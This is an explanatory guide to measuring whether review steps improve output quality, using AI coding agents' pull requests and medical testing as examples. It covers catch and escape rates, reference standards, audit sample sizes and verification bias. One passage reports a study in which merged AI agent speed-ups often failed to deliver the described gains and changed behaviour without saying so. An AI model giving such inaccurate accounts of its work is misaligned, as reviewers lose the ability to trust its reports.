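# How to measure whether a review step improves output quality

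## What a review step does, and why its pass rate says little

A review step is a point in a workflow where a person or a program must pass or reject a piece of work before anyone uses it. Examples include an editor approving copy and an inspector checking goods on a production line. In software, the usual form is code review, in which a programmer or an AI system submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and someone else examines it before it joins the codebase.

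AI systems now do much of the writing and a growing part of the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 47% said that AI agents review their own code. Public records show far less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports recorded human participation in 15.9% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may read a change without leaving a record.

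Review follows much the same sequence in every field. A person or system produces the work, and a reviewer passes, rejects or repairs it. Work that passes goes into use, and some of its faults come to light weeks or months later, in a crash or a complaint, while others never do. A defect is a fault that the owner of the task would want fixed if they knew of it, whether or not the rubric (the written criteria for signing off) mentions it. Reviewers have to decide before most of the evidence of defects exists, so a log of approvals records what they decided but not which decisions were right.

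### Four outcomes and four rates

Each reviewed item is either sound or defective, and the reviewer either passes it or does not. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer passes the item | Reviewer rejects or repairs the item |
|---|---|---|
| Sound item | Correct pass | False rejection |
| Defective item | Escaped defect | Catch |

Four rates follow from the table. The pass rate is the share of all reviewed items that the reviewer passes. The catch rate is the share of defective items that the reviewer rejects or repairs, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. The escape rate is the share of passed items that are defective.

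A reviewer with a catch rate of 90% misses 10% of defective items. The escape rate, which is the share of passed items that are defective, also depends on how many items were defective before review. If the reviewer rejects no sound work, the escape rate is about 0.1% when one item in a hundred was defective and about 9% when half were.

Write d for the defect rate before review, c for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate. Then:

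pass rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c)

escape rate = d(1 − c) ÷ pass rate

The pass rate combines sound items that the reviewer correctly let through with defective items that the reviewer missed. The escape rate is the defective share of the items that passed. Both formulas treat a repaired item as one that did not pass as submitted. If authors fix and resubmit every rejected item, and the fixes work, every item is eventually used and the defective share of the final output is d(1 − c).

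The pass rate is the only one of these quantities that an ordinary workflow records. To measure the others, someone has to check independently which items were defective, for instance by auditing a sample of the passed work.

### Two reviewers with the same pass rate

Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 100 are defective, so the defect rate d is 10%. A perfect reviewer rejects those 100 and passes the other 900. The pass rate is 90% and the escape rate is zero.

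A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects one item in ten at random would, on average, have the same 90% pass rate. This reviewer would reject about 10 of the 100 defective items and 90 of the 900 sound ones, leaving 90 defective items and 810 sound ones. The items that pass would be 10% defective, the same proportion as before the review, so the review would discard 90 sound items without improving quality.

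Many other reviewers could fall between these two and have the same pass rate. One who catches 55 of the defective items and wrongly rejects 45 of the sound ones also passes 900, with an escape rate of 5%. A manager who saw only the approval log could not tell the three apart. In general, passed work is cleaner than submitted work only when the reviewer rejects a larger share of defective items than of sound ones (c > f).

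A low pass rate is also weak evidence of careful review. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment in which 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the acceptable ones. With those error rates, inspectors would pass 60% of a batch in which 10% of the parts were defective. The share of defective parts would fall to 2.5% among those passed, but 315 of every 400 rejected parts would be acceptable.

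A reviewer who rejects more work can also miss more errors. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises a study in which radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also tended to miss more cases. The proposed explanation is that less skilled radiologists know that missing a case is harmful, so they flag more patients to be safe, but still miss more of the sick ones.

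The catch rate is not enough by itself either, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 100% of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, notes that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion". It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting false alarms as well.

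A gate that passes everything is the other extreme. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could flag a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a hard-coded check, so poor handling of an order never affected the result. In the formula, c and f are both zero for such a gate, so its pass rate is 100% whatever the defect rate, and its escape rate is d.

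### Why a pass rate rises

A rising pass rate may mean that the work has improved, the reviewer has become less strict, or the tasks have become easier, but teams tend to see it as good news. The table gives an invented example in which each of these changes raises the pass rate from 80% to 87.5%.

| | Defect rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Pass rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
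| Starting point | 20% | 60% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Better work | 5% | 60% | 10% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Laxer reviewer | 20% | 42.5% | 5% | 87.5% | 13.1% |
| Easier tasks | 5% | 60% | 10% | 87.5% | 2.3% |

The escape rate falls by three quarters when the work improves and rises when the reviewer becomes laxer. The rows for easier tasks and better work are identical, so the totals also can't distinguish between those two causes. For example, the starting mix could be half simple tasks, with a 5% defect rate, and half hard ones, with a 35% defect rate. If the team stops submitting the hard tasks, every total improves, although nobody does either kind of task any better than before. Only a breakdown by type of task would reveal this.

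The laxer reviewer in the table is almost as skilled as the one at the starting point. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, distinguishes between the ability to tell good from bad and the readiness to object. For checking tasks, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* measures ability as d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. (The symbol d′ is unrelated to the defect rate d.) Both reviewers have a d′ of about 1.5, but the laxer one has a higher threshold for objecting and so rejects a smaller share of both good and bad work.

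In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so the tasks had not obviously become easier, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals. That is plausible, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and they acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality.

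*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five AI agents and found that acceptance rates varied with the type of task. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that mostly builds features. Overall, OpenAI's Codex had 77.9% of its pull requests accepted against 61.6% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, yet Devin was ahead on test-writing tasks, 64.7% to 59.6%. The gap between documentation and features may not reflect a difference in quality, because maintainers may hold documentation to a lower standard. Devin's acceptance rate also rose from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks while its share of feature work grew. Easier tasks are unlikely to explain that rise, which leaves better code, more lenient reviewers or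 users who had learned what to ask of it.

These two studies use the same public dataset, but their headline rates differ by a factor of about two. Yu and colleagues count individual reviews, many of which end in a comment with no verdict. Pinna and colleagues count closed pull requests and measure how many of them the maintainers merged. Readers therefore need to know the denominator of a pass rate before they can interpret it.

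A pass rate can stay steady while the review process changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined a software company whose volume of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The merge rate hardly changed. He and colleagues conclude that it is weak evidence about quality, because the review process had changed.

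### Working backwards from the pass rate

Could a team correct for its reviewer's mistakes and recover the true defect rate? In principle, yes. Write r for the share of items that the reviewer rejects, which is one minus the pass rate. Rearranging the first formula gives:

d = (r − f) ÷ (c − f)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to infer how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation for language models that grade other models' work.

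The catch rate c and the false rejection rate f have to be estimated separately, and small errors in them can greatly change the calculated defect rate. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of items and catches 60% of defective ones. The true defect rate is 16.7% if the false rejection rate is zero, 9.1% if it is 5%, and zero if it is 10%. If a reviewer rejects at random, c equals f, so the denominator c − f is zero and the pass rate holds no information about quality.

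A reviewer's c and f are also not fixed. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a "fault rate effect" in factories, where inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each successive reinspection. The error rates a team measures on one batch of work may not hold for a cleaner batch.

### Three questions that the pass rate does not answer

People who ask for a pass rate usually want it as a proxy for whether the output is good, whether the reviewer judges well, or whether the review improves the final output. The same workflow can do well on one of these and badly on another.

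Output quality depends on the defects left in the work people use. If authors produce work with a 1% defect rate and the reviewer passes all of it unread, the output is good, but the review did not improve it.

The catch rate and the false rejection rate together measure how well a reviewer judges. A reviewer who catches 90% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound items is a good judge by most standards. But if half the items they review are defective, 9.5% of the items they pass will still be defective, which many owners would find unacceptable.

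Measuring whether the review improves the final output requires a comparison with what would have happened without the review. The fall from d to the escape rate, here from 50% to 9.5%, equals the benefit only if nothing else would change without the reviewer. Automated tests later in the process might have caught the same defects. Authors might take less care because they expect someone to check their work, or more care because they expect someone to notice their mistakes. A reviewer's repair can also introduce a new defect.

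*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this causal test into its definition of human oversight of AI systems. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by the number of approvals. Including severity is useful because an escape rate counts a misspelt label and a leaked password as one defect each.

Few software teams collect the data needed to tell whether review improves quality. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey that Kerner describes, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no code review metrics.

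## Deciding what counts as a defect and how it will be found

To measure a review, a team needs a reference standard, which is a judgement or test separate from the review that the team treats as correct about which items are defective. If the team used its reviewers' comments as the full list of defects, the reviewers' catch rate would be 100% by definition.

Many benchmarks of automated code review come close to this mistake because they score a program by how well its comments match human reviewers' comments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that human comments miss valid points and include nitpicks that code authors accept for social reasons. A program that finds a fault the human reviewers missed gets no credit for it and may lose marks.

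### Four kinds of reference standard

| Reference standard | What it misses | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Expert re-examination | Faults that do not show on reading, and blind spots the expert shares with the reviewer | Hours or days after the review |
| Execution or formal checking | Anything outside the inputs tested or the written specification | Minutes to days, once a test exists |
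| Comparison with source documents | Errors in the sources, and requirements nobody wrote down | Minutes to hours per item |
| Signals after release, such as reverts, follow-up fixes, complaints and incidents | Faults that nobody notices, reports or fixes | Weeks to years |

Experts can re-examine almost any kind of work without a test or a specification, but they often disagree. Even a check of known faults can be unreliable. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compiled 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then checked whether the entries were right. In a sample of 100 entries, an AI agent rejected 17 and a manual check rejected 12, but only 6 were rejected by both.

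Reviewers can learn things by running the work that they cannot learn by reading it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that AI agents had made to speed up software. They timed the code from before and after each change, with 12 runs at each of three workload sizes. Eighteen changes delivered the improvement, three delivered less than described, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen also changed the program's behavior in ways not mentioned in their descriptions.

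Whether a performance fix counts as a failure depends on what the tester runs. One of the changes Qi and colleagues tested searched a list in a new way, which was 9% slower than the old code on four entries and 4.8 times faster on 600. The tests that come with a piece of work may also be too weak to use as a reference standard. In 28 cases the accompanying tests would run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed, so they could not show whether the change had worked. One test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, when the old code already took about 0.04 milliseconds. Qi and colleagues picked changes that were easy to run in isolation, so the failure rate they found, nine in 30, may be higher than the rate among merged performance fixes in general.

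Formal checking, in which a program verifies a proof that the work meets a specification, can cover every possible input, but it cannot detect errors or omissions in the specification.

For a report, summary or translation, an auditor can trace each statement to its source, but this check can miss defects that violate only unwritten requirements. Research on software bugs gives a rough indication of how common such defects are. For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted bugs that a reader could recognise from a codebase alone, using its documentation, tests and the standards it refers to. They started with bugs that maintainers had fixed and asked three language models, three times each, whether each bug met this condition. Requiring a unanimous yes removed 40% of the candidates. Some of those rejections probably reflect the strictness of the rule, but the figure suggests that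 a sizeable share of real faults contradict only unwritten expectations.

Signals after release show what went wrong in use, but they can be very slow. Lieret and colleagues examined each project at a point in its history when the faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days and the fix was another 293 days away. They chose points when many bugs existed at once, which favours long-lived bugs, so the typical delay is probably shorter. Fixes also lag behind discovery. *SoK* (2026), a study of bugs in operating system kernels, reports a median of about three weeks between an automated test first crashing the system and the fix. On average, about half of the total delay passed before anyone posted a patch.

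Many real faults never lead to a complaint or a fix. Most of what AI agents found in the *PROBE* projects matched nothing that maintainers had fixed, yet a panel of language models confirmed 84% of these unmatched findings as real bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Counting later fixes therefore misses many faults, though it may capture more of the ones that users run into. A team that has the resources for both should audit for an early answer, then use complaints and fixes to find what its auditors missed.

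### Writing the definition before the audit

If auditors define a defect only after seeing the results, they can make a review look better or worse by moving borderline cases in or out. A usable definition specifies the expectation that a defective item fails to meet. Lieret and colleagues used what the documentation, types, tests or referenced standards implied about the software's behaviour. A team that checks written reports could use the brief, the source data and the organisation's policies. A defect is any fault the owner would want fixed, so the definition also needs to let the owner judge faults that nobody foresaw.

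Two levels of severity are easier to apply consistently than four. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort bugs into critical, high, medium and low, and compared 40 of its labels with human ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 with four levels and 0.90 when they merged critical with high and medium with low. However, merging levels can put a leaked password in the same group as a moderately serious fault, so it helps to record the consequences of each major defect as well.

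Matters of taste need their own rule. Yang and colleagues excluded comments about style, naming and restructuring, as well as concerns that later replies had resolved or rejected. A simple general rule is to count an objection only if the auditor can name the requirement the work breaks or the harm it would cause. Auditors can log other objections as preferences and leave them out of the escape rate. If the owner cares about tone, the written requirements should cover it.

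The observation window is the period after approval during which a complaint or fix counts. Every item should get the same window, so the team should leave out items whose window hasn't ended yet. The table shows an invented definition for a team that approves AI-drafted replies to customers' billing questions.

| Part of the definition | Example |
|---|---|
| Defect | A statement that contradicts the account record or the published terms, or an omission that would mislead the customer about what they owe |
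| Major | The customer could pay the wrong amount or miss a deadline, or the reply reveals someone else's data |
| Minor | Any other defect |
| Taste | Wording counts only if it breaks a named rule in the style guide |
| Window | Complaints and corrections within 90 days of sending, counted only for replies at least 90 days old |
| Unforeseen faults | The head of billing decides, without knowing who reviewed the reply |

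### Follow-up fixes and code quality after merging

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used follow-up fixes to judge 4,505 merged pull requests from five AI agents in popular open-source projects. They first looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, merged in the same project within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files such as changelogs, which nearly every change touches. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each candidate fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced.

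Of the merged pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. A team that counted every later fix to the same file would have overstated the rate about fivefold. An annotator rechecked a sample and confirmed 90% of the language model's positive verdicts, which would lower the 4.5% to about 4.1%. As with severity, agreement was better with simpler labels. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.77 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.60 for a choice of three.

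Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over the same period and found a verified fix for 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison adjusts for the project but not for the size or type of change. The agent that made the original change also made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. Agents may open a separate pull request for a small repair more readily than people do, which would raise their count without any difference in quality. Both rates are minimums, because the method misses fixes that arrive after 30 days, touch only other files or are combined with other work.

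Changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others at merge time. Across all projects, they had received slightly less review time and slightly fewer review comments. Within a project, with the number of files held constant, the link with comments was reversed, and a change with ten times as many comments had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. The amount of review is therefore a poor measure of quality. The clearest warning sign within a project was the number of commits, the saved steps that make up a change. Ten times as many commits went with 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, but a tenfold difference is large when most of these agents had a median of two to four commits per pull request.

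Static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, gives a result immediately. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran one such program, SonarQube, on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents in Python projects, and counted the new issues. The average ranged from 0.5 new issues per pull request for Codex to 8.3 for Cursor, although a single pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues.

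When Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of issues by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. Cursor still had a higher median, and with only 40 pull requests from Cursor and 15 from Claude Code, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Adjusting for size is a fair way to compare authors, but a reviewer approves whole changes, and more faults can get through in a large change even if it has an ordinary number of faults per line.

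Many owners would not count most of these issues as defects. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were "code smells", such as duplicated text and overly complex functions, which make code harder to maintain. SonarQube rated half of them critical, so a team should check a tool's severity scale against the owner's priorities before adopting it. Only 48 issues were bugs, but the tool put 41 of those in its most severe category. The study had no human-written fixes for comparison, so it cannot show whether agents do worse than people.

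A count of new issues also leaves out the old ones that a change removes. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports both. AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 removed, 432,748 added), but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

### Linking a later bug to the change that caused it

A later bug counts against a review only if the team can identify the approved change that introduced it. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they built a benchmark, described in October 2026, with 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from a company's private code. In each task, an AI reviewer examines a pull request known to contain a bug.

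The open-source tasks fall into two equal groups. One group covers bugs that people caught before merging, which Yang and colleagues found in review comments that the author had acted on. The other covers bugs that people found after merging, which they traced as follows:

1. Find a merged pull request that fixes a bug described in an issue report.
2. Identify the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
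3. Search the version history for the pull requests that last touched those lines, and choose the one responsible for the largest share.
4. Ask a language model whether that pull request really introduced the bug, since the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it.

The fourth step kept 736 of the 1,168 links that reached it. Yang and colleagues later checked 40 finished tasks by hand and judged 37 valid.

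The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its top five comments. Bugs that human reviewers catch seem easier to find than those they miss, so a benchmark made only of caught bugs would overstate an automated reviewer's performance. The benchmark includes equal numbers of the two kinds by design, so the split is not evidence that human reviewers catch half of all bugs.

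The second and third steps follow a common method called SZZ, which makes many mistakes when used alone. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 79 bugs for which developers had named the change responsible. The basic version found 52 of the 79 causes but also flagged 134 other changes. It fails when the cause and the fix are in different places. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update a call to it elsewhere. The fix changes the call, so tracing that line's history does not lead to the renaming.

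Claude Code, an AI agent, scored 0.77 on F1 when it could search the history freely. Six versions of SZZ that rely on fixed rules scored between 0.33 and 0.50. F1 combines the share of answers that were right with the share of causes found.

Kondo and colleagues then examined the 22 cases in which the agent disagreed with the recorded answer at least once. The agent was wrong in six, the record was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous or incomplete, including two that depended on whether slow performance or a static-analysis warning counts as a bug. With corrected labels and without the unclear cases, the agent's score rose to 0.94.

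In four of the ambiguous cases, one change introduced a dormant fault and a later change triggered it. A team needs a rule for such cases and could, for example, assign the fault to the earlier change if its reviewer could have recognised the fault at the time, and otherwise to the later change.

It is easier to record which change caused a defect when fixing it than to work it out later. Linux kernel developers conventionally name the faulty change in a "Fixes" tag, and *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) uses these tags to trace repairs over many years. Teams outside software can record the same link by attaching the approved item's reference number to every complaint and correction.

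### How scrutiny and time change the count

The number of recorded defects depends on how hard people look for them. From 2018 to 2025, kernel code of a given age received fixes at a nearly constant rate. In the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old received about three times as many fixes as usual, even after Beale allowed for more complete tagging. The quality of code written years earlier could not have fallen, so Beale attributes the rise to better detection. AI tools are the likely cause, since 30% of the fixes to older code were declared as AI-assisted and many others came from first-time contributors.

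A team that gives its auditors better tools can expect a similar jump in the number of defects found. To check whether the work has become worse, the team can use the new tools to re-audit a sample of older approved items. If those also yield more defects than before, detection has improved. Comparisons between groups have the same problem, because people who distrust AI-written work may examine it more closely and therefore find more defects.

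People can also shift their attention away from new work. While developers were repairing old kernel code in mid-2026, the number of follow-ups per new fix within 30 days fell by roughly half. Beale notes that the new fixes may have been better or easier, or that people may have put off looking for faults in them.

Almost any review looks good if you track defects for only a short time afterward. Beale followed about 71,000 kernel fixes from 2018 to 2023 and counted the further fixes needed to correct them.

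| Time since the original fix | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up fixes per 100 fixes | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

A 30-day window would have captured less than a third of the follow-ups that appeared within three years. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the follow-up fixes made within 30 days arrived in the first week, but we can't tell from their data how many came after 30 days.

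Unequal follow-up windows can also create a false trend. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) tracks the quarterly share of pull requests that introduced a bug and suggests that a decline may reflect better AI models. Unless every quarter had the same follow-up time, the measured share would fall somewhat even if quality stayed the same, because people had less time to find bugs in the newest code.

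Teams can avoid this by comparing batches at the same age, such as the January and June approvals at 90 days each. With a long enough history, they can also estimate how many defects have yet to appear. For kernel fixes made from 2018 to 2023, the two-year count was consistently between 1.45 and 1.48 times the 180-day count. A forecast based on that ratio is reliable only while detection stays the same, and detection changed in 2026.

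## Auditing a sample of the work marked passed

A team can measure its escape rate directly by taking a random sample of the items that passed review and examining them again, more thoroughly. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every item that passed during the period, in the version that people used.
2. Draw the sample from that list with a random number generator.
3. Remove the first decision, the reviewer's name and the reviewer's comments, then shuffle the items.
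4. Have two auditors examine each item separately against the reference standard and note the evidence for every defect.
5. Settle their disagreements with a written rule.
6. Divide the number of defective items by the number audited, and report the result with a confidence interval.

The version in step 1 matters because repairs can add faults. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) studies an AI system that answers cardiology questions, checks each claim against medical guidelines and rewrites the claims that fail. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker had flagged, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them. An audit of the first drafts would have missed those 17.

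A team can generalise from the sample because step 2 draws it at random. Suppose 10,000 items pass and auditors find no defects in 100 of them. The other 9,900 could all be defective, so the verdicts alone are consistent with any escape rate from 0% to 99%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for checks on language models' answers, and distinguishes them from the much narrower intervals that random sampling justifies. The narrower interval is no longer justified if auditors choose the items themselves or replace the ones that are hard to examine.

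Hiding the first decision from the auditors does little good if they know that every item passed. Mixing in some rejected items solves this, and the team needs those items anyway to calculate the catch rate.

Other information can sway auditors too. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited a language model that had labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, for a study of how remote work relates to pay. One person read 200 postings with the salary visible and later read them again with it hidden. The slope between pay and the reader's "remote" verdicts was about three times as large when the salary was visible. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 95% interval for the difference in slopes runs from 0.01 to 0.18.

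Auditors can also hide too much. Farahat at first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6% to 12% of postings this also removed the evidence about remote work. Masking only the pay amounts fixed the problem.

Auditors often disagree, even on a simple question. Farahat's two readers, a person and a language model, initially agreed on 67% to 73% of postings. Most of their disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a hybrid job counts as remote, and one written rule settled them. Farahat marked postings with no information about where the work took place as undetermined and calculated the results under two assumptions. Auditors of passed work can do the same. If they find 9 defective items in 300 and can't decide about another 6, the estimated escape rate is between 3% and 5%, before allowing for sampling error.

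### How many items to audit

If the true escape rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest escape rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Items audited, none defective | Highest plausible escape rate |
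|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A clean audit of 100 items is therefore weak evidence for a team that can tolerate only one defect in a hundred. Showing that the defect rate is below 1% takes 299 clean items. If the auditors find one defect, they need 473 items in total, and if they find two, they need 628. The team should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the numbers look good makes the stated confidence too high.

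Farahat applied this calculation to about 28,500 postings that the language model had not labelled remote and that contained no remote-work keyword. The auditors read 336 of them and found no remote jobs, so the share of remote jobs in the whole group was probably below 0.9%. Before the last round of auditing, this upper limit was 3.3%.

If an audit finds any defects, the estimated defect rate needs both a lower and an upper bound. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for audits in which 5% of the items are defective.

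| Items audited | Defective | 95% interval for the escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. The sample size needed is roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m², where p is the expected escape rate and m is the margin of error. A team that expects a rate of 5% and wants to know it to within 2 percentage points needs to audit about 456 items.

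The total number of passed items has little effect on the audit's precision unless the audit covers a large part of them. A sample of 300 from 3,000 items has a typical error only about 5% smaller than a sample of 300 from a million.

These calculations assume that the auditors make no mistakes. If they find only 80% of defects, an escape rate of up to 3.7% is plausible even after a clean audit of 100 items. False alarms have a larger effect when defects are rare. Suppose 3% of passed items are defective, and the auditors find 80% of those but also wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones. They would report a rate of 4.3%, and almost half of the "defects" would be false alarms.

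Choi and colleagues show that a team can correct for its auditors' mistakes with the same formula that estimates a defect rate from an imperfect reviewer's pass rate. This requires a set of items whose true status has been established by a more reliable process, such as a panel of experts. Auditing more items doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the auditors' own error rates, so at some point checking the auditors is a better use of effort.

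### Auditing rejected items to find the catch rate

An audit of passed items can find only the defects the reviewer missed. To calculate the catch rate, the team also has to sample the rejected items and find out how many were defective. It must keep the version the author submitted, since a repaired version no longer contains the defect.

Write P for the number of items passed and e for the escape rate. Write R for the number rejected or repaired, and g for the share of those that were defective as submitted. Then:

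catch rate = Rg ÷ (Rg + Pe)

false rejection rate = R(1 − g) ÷ (R(1 − g) + P(1 − e))

For example, a reviewer passes 850 items and rejects 150. Auditors find defects in 8 of 200 passed items (4%) and 48 of 60 rejected ones (80%). At those rates, the reviewer missed about 34 defective items and caught about 120, so the catch rate is 78% and the false rejection rate is 3.5%.

Pooling the audited items overstates the reviewer's catch rate. The auditors checked 40% of the rejected items but only 24% of the passed ones, so defects the reviewer caught are overrepresented. Of the 56 defective items the auditors found, the reviewer had rejected 48, which gives an inflated catch rate of 86%.

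Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination, and the researchers then treat the people examined as representative. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales each verified group up to its full size, as the formulas above do.

The bias can be large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to everyone in each group lowers the estimate to 67 of 117, or 57%.

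Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Teams that check only what a reviewer flagged don't see what the reviewer missed. In Farahat's data, about 95% of the postings that the language model labelled remote were remote according to their text, so someone who checked only those would have thought the labels excellent. But the model had missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Those missed postings were all in the much larger group that the model had not labelled remote, which such a check ignores.

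The escape rate is easier to estimate than the catch rate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the equivalent medical measure is unbiased if the decision to verify a patient depends only on the test result, but becomes biased if it also depends on other information about the patient. So a team can estimate the escape rate from a random sample of passed items, but if the sample favours items with complaints, the team needs to correct for that in the calculation.

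Even a corrected catch rate can be very uncertain, because it may depend on a few escaped defects. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected estimate rises from 57% to 77% if the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans find two cancers rather than five. With one cancer it is 87%, and with none it is 100%. They also discuss a study that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case among the people examined would have reduced that rate to 70%.

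The reviewer's 78% catch rate is uncertain too. Finding 8 defects in 200 passed items is consistent with an escape rate between 2.0% and 7.7%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, even if the figure for rejected items is exact. A team should report that range and be especially suspicious of a perfect catch rate based on a small audit.

### Dividing the sample between groups

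A simple random sample may contain very few of the items that matter most. If 2% of passed items are contracts, an audit of 100 items will include about two of them. A stratified sample avoids this by drawing separately from each defined group and then weighting the results by the groups' true sizes:

escape rate = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + …

The estimate's standard error (its typical error) is approximately the square root of the sum, over all groups, of W² × e(1 − e) ÷ n. For each group, W is its share of all passed items, n is the number of its items audited, and e is the escape rate found in that sample.

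Proportional allocation gives each group a share of the audit equal to its share of the passed items. Neyman allocation minimises the sampling error of the overall estimate by making the number of items audited in each group proportional to W × √(e(1 − e)), where W is the group's share of the passed items and e is the fraction of the group's items that are faulty. It takes more items from groups that are large or mixed in quality, and fewer from groups in which nearly every item is sound.

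The table compares these methods with an equal split, using an invented team that can audit 300 items. The team passes 9,000 routine items with a 1% escape rate and 1,000 complex items with a 10% escape rate, so its overall escape rate is 1.9%.

| Allocation | Routine items audited | Complex items audited | Typical error, overall rate | Typical error, complex items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 270 | 30 | 0.77 points | 5.5 points |
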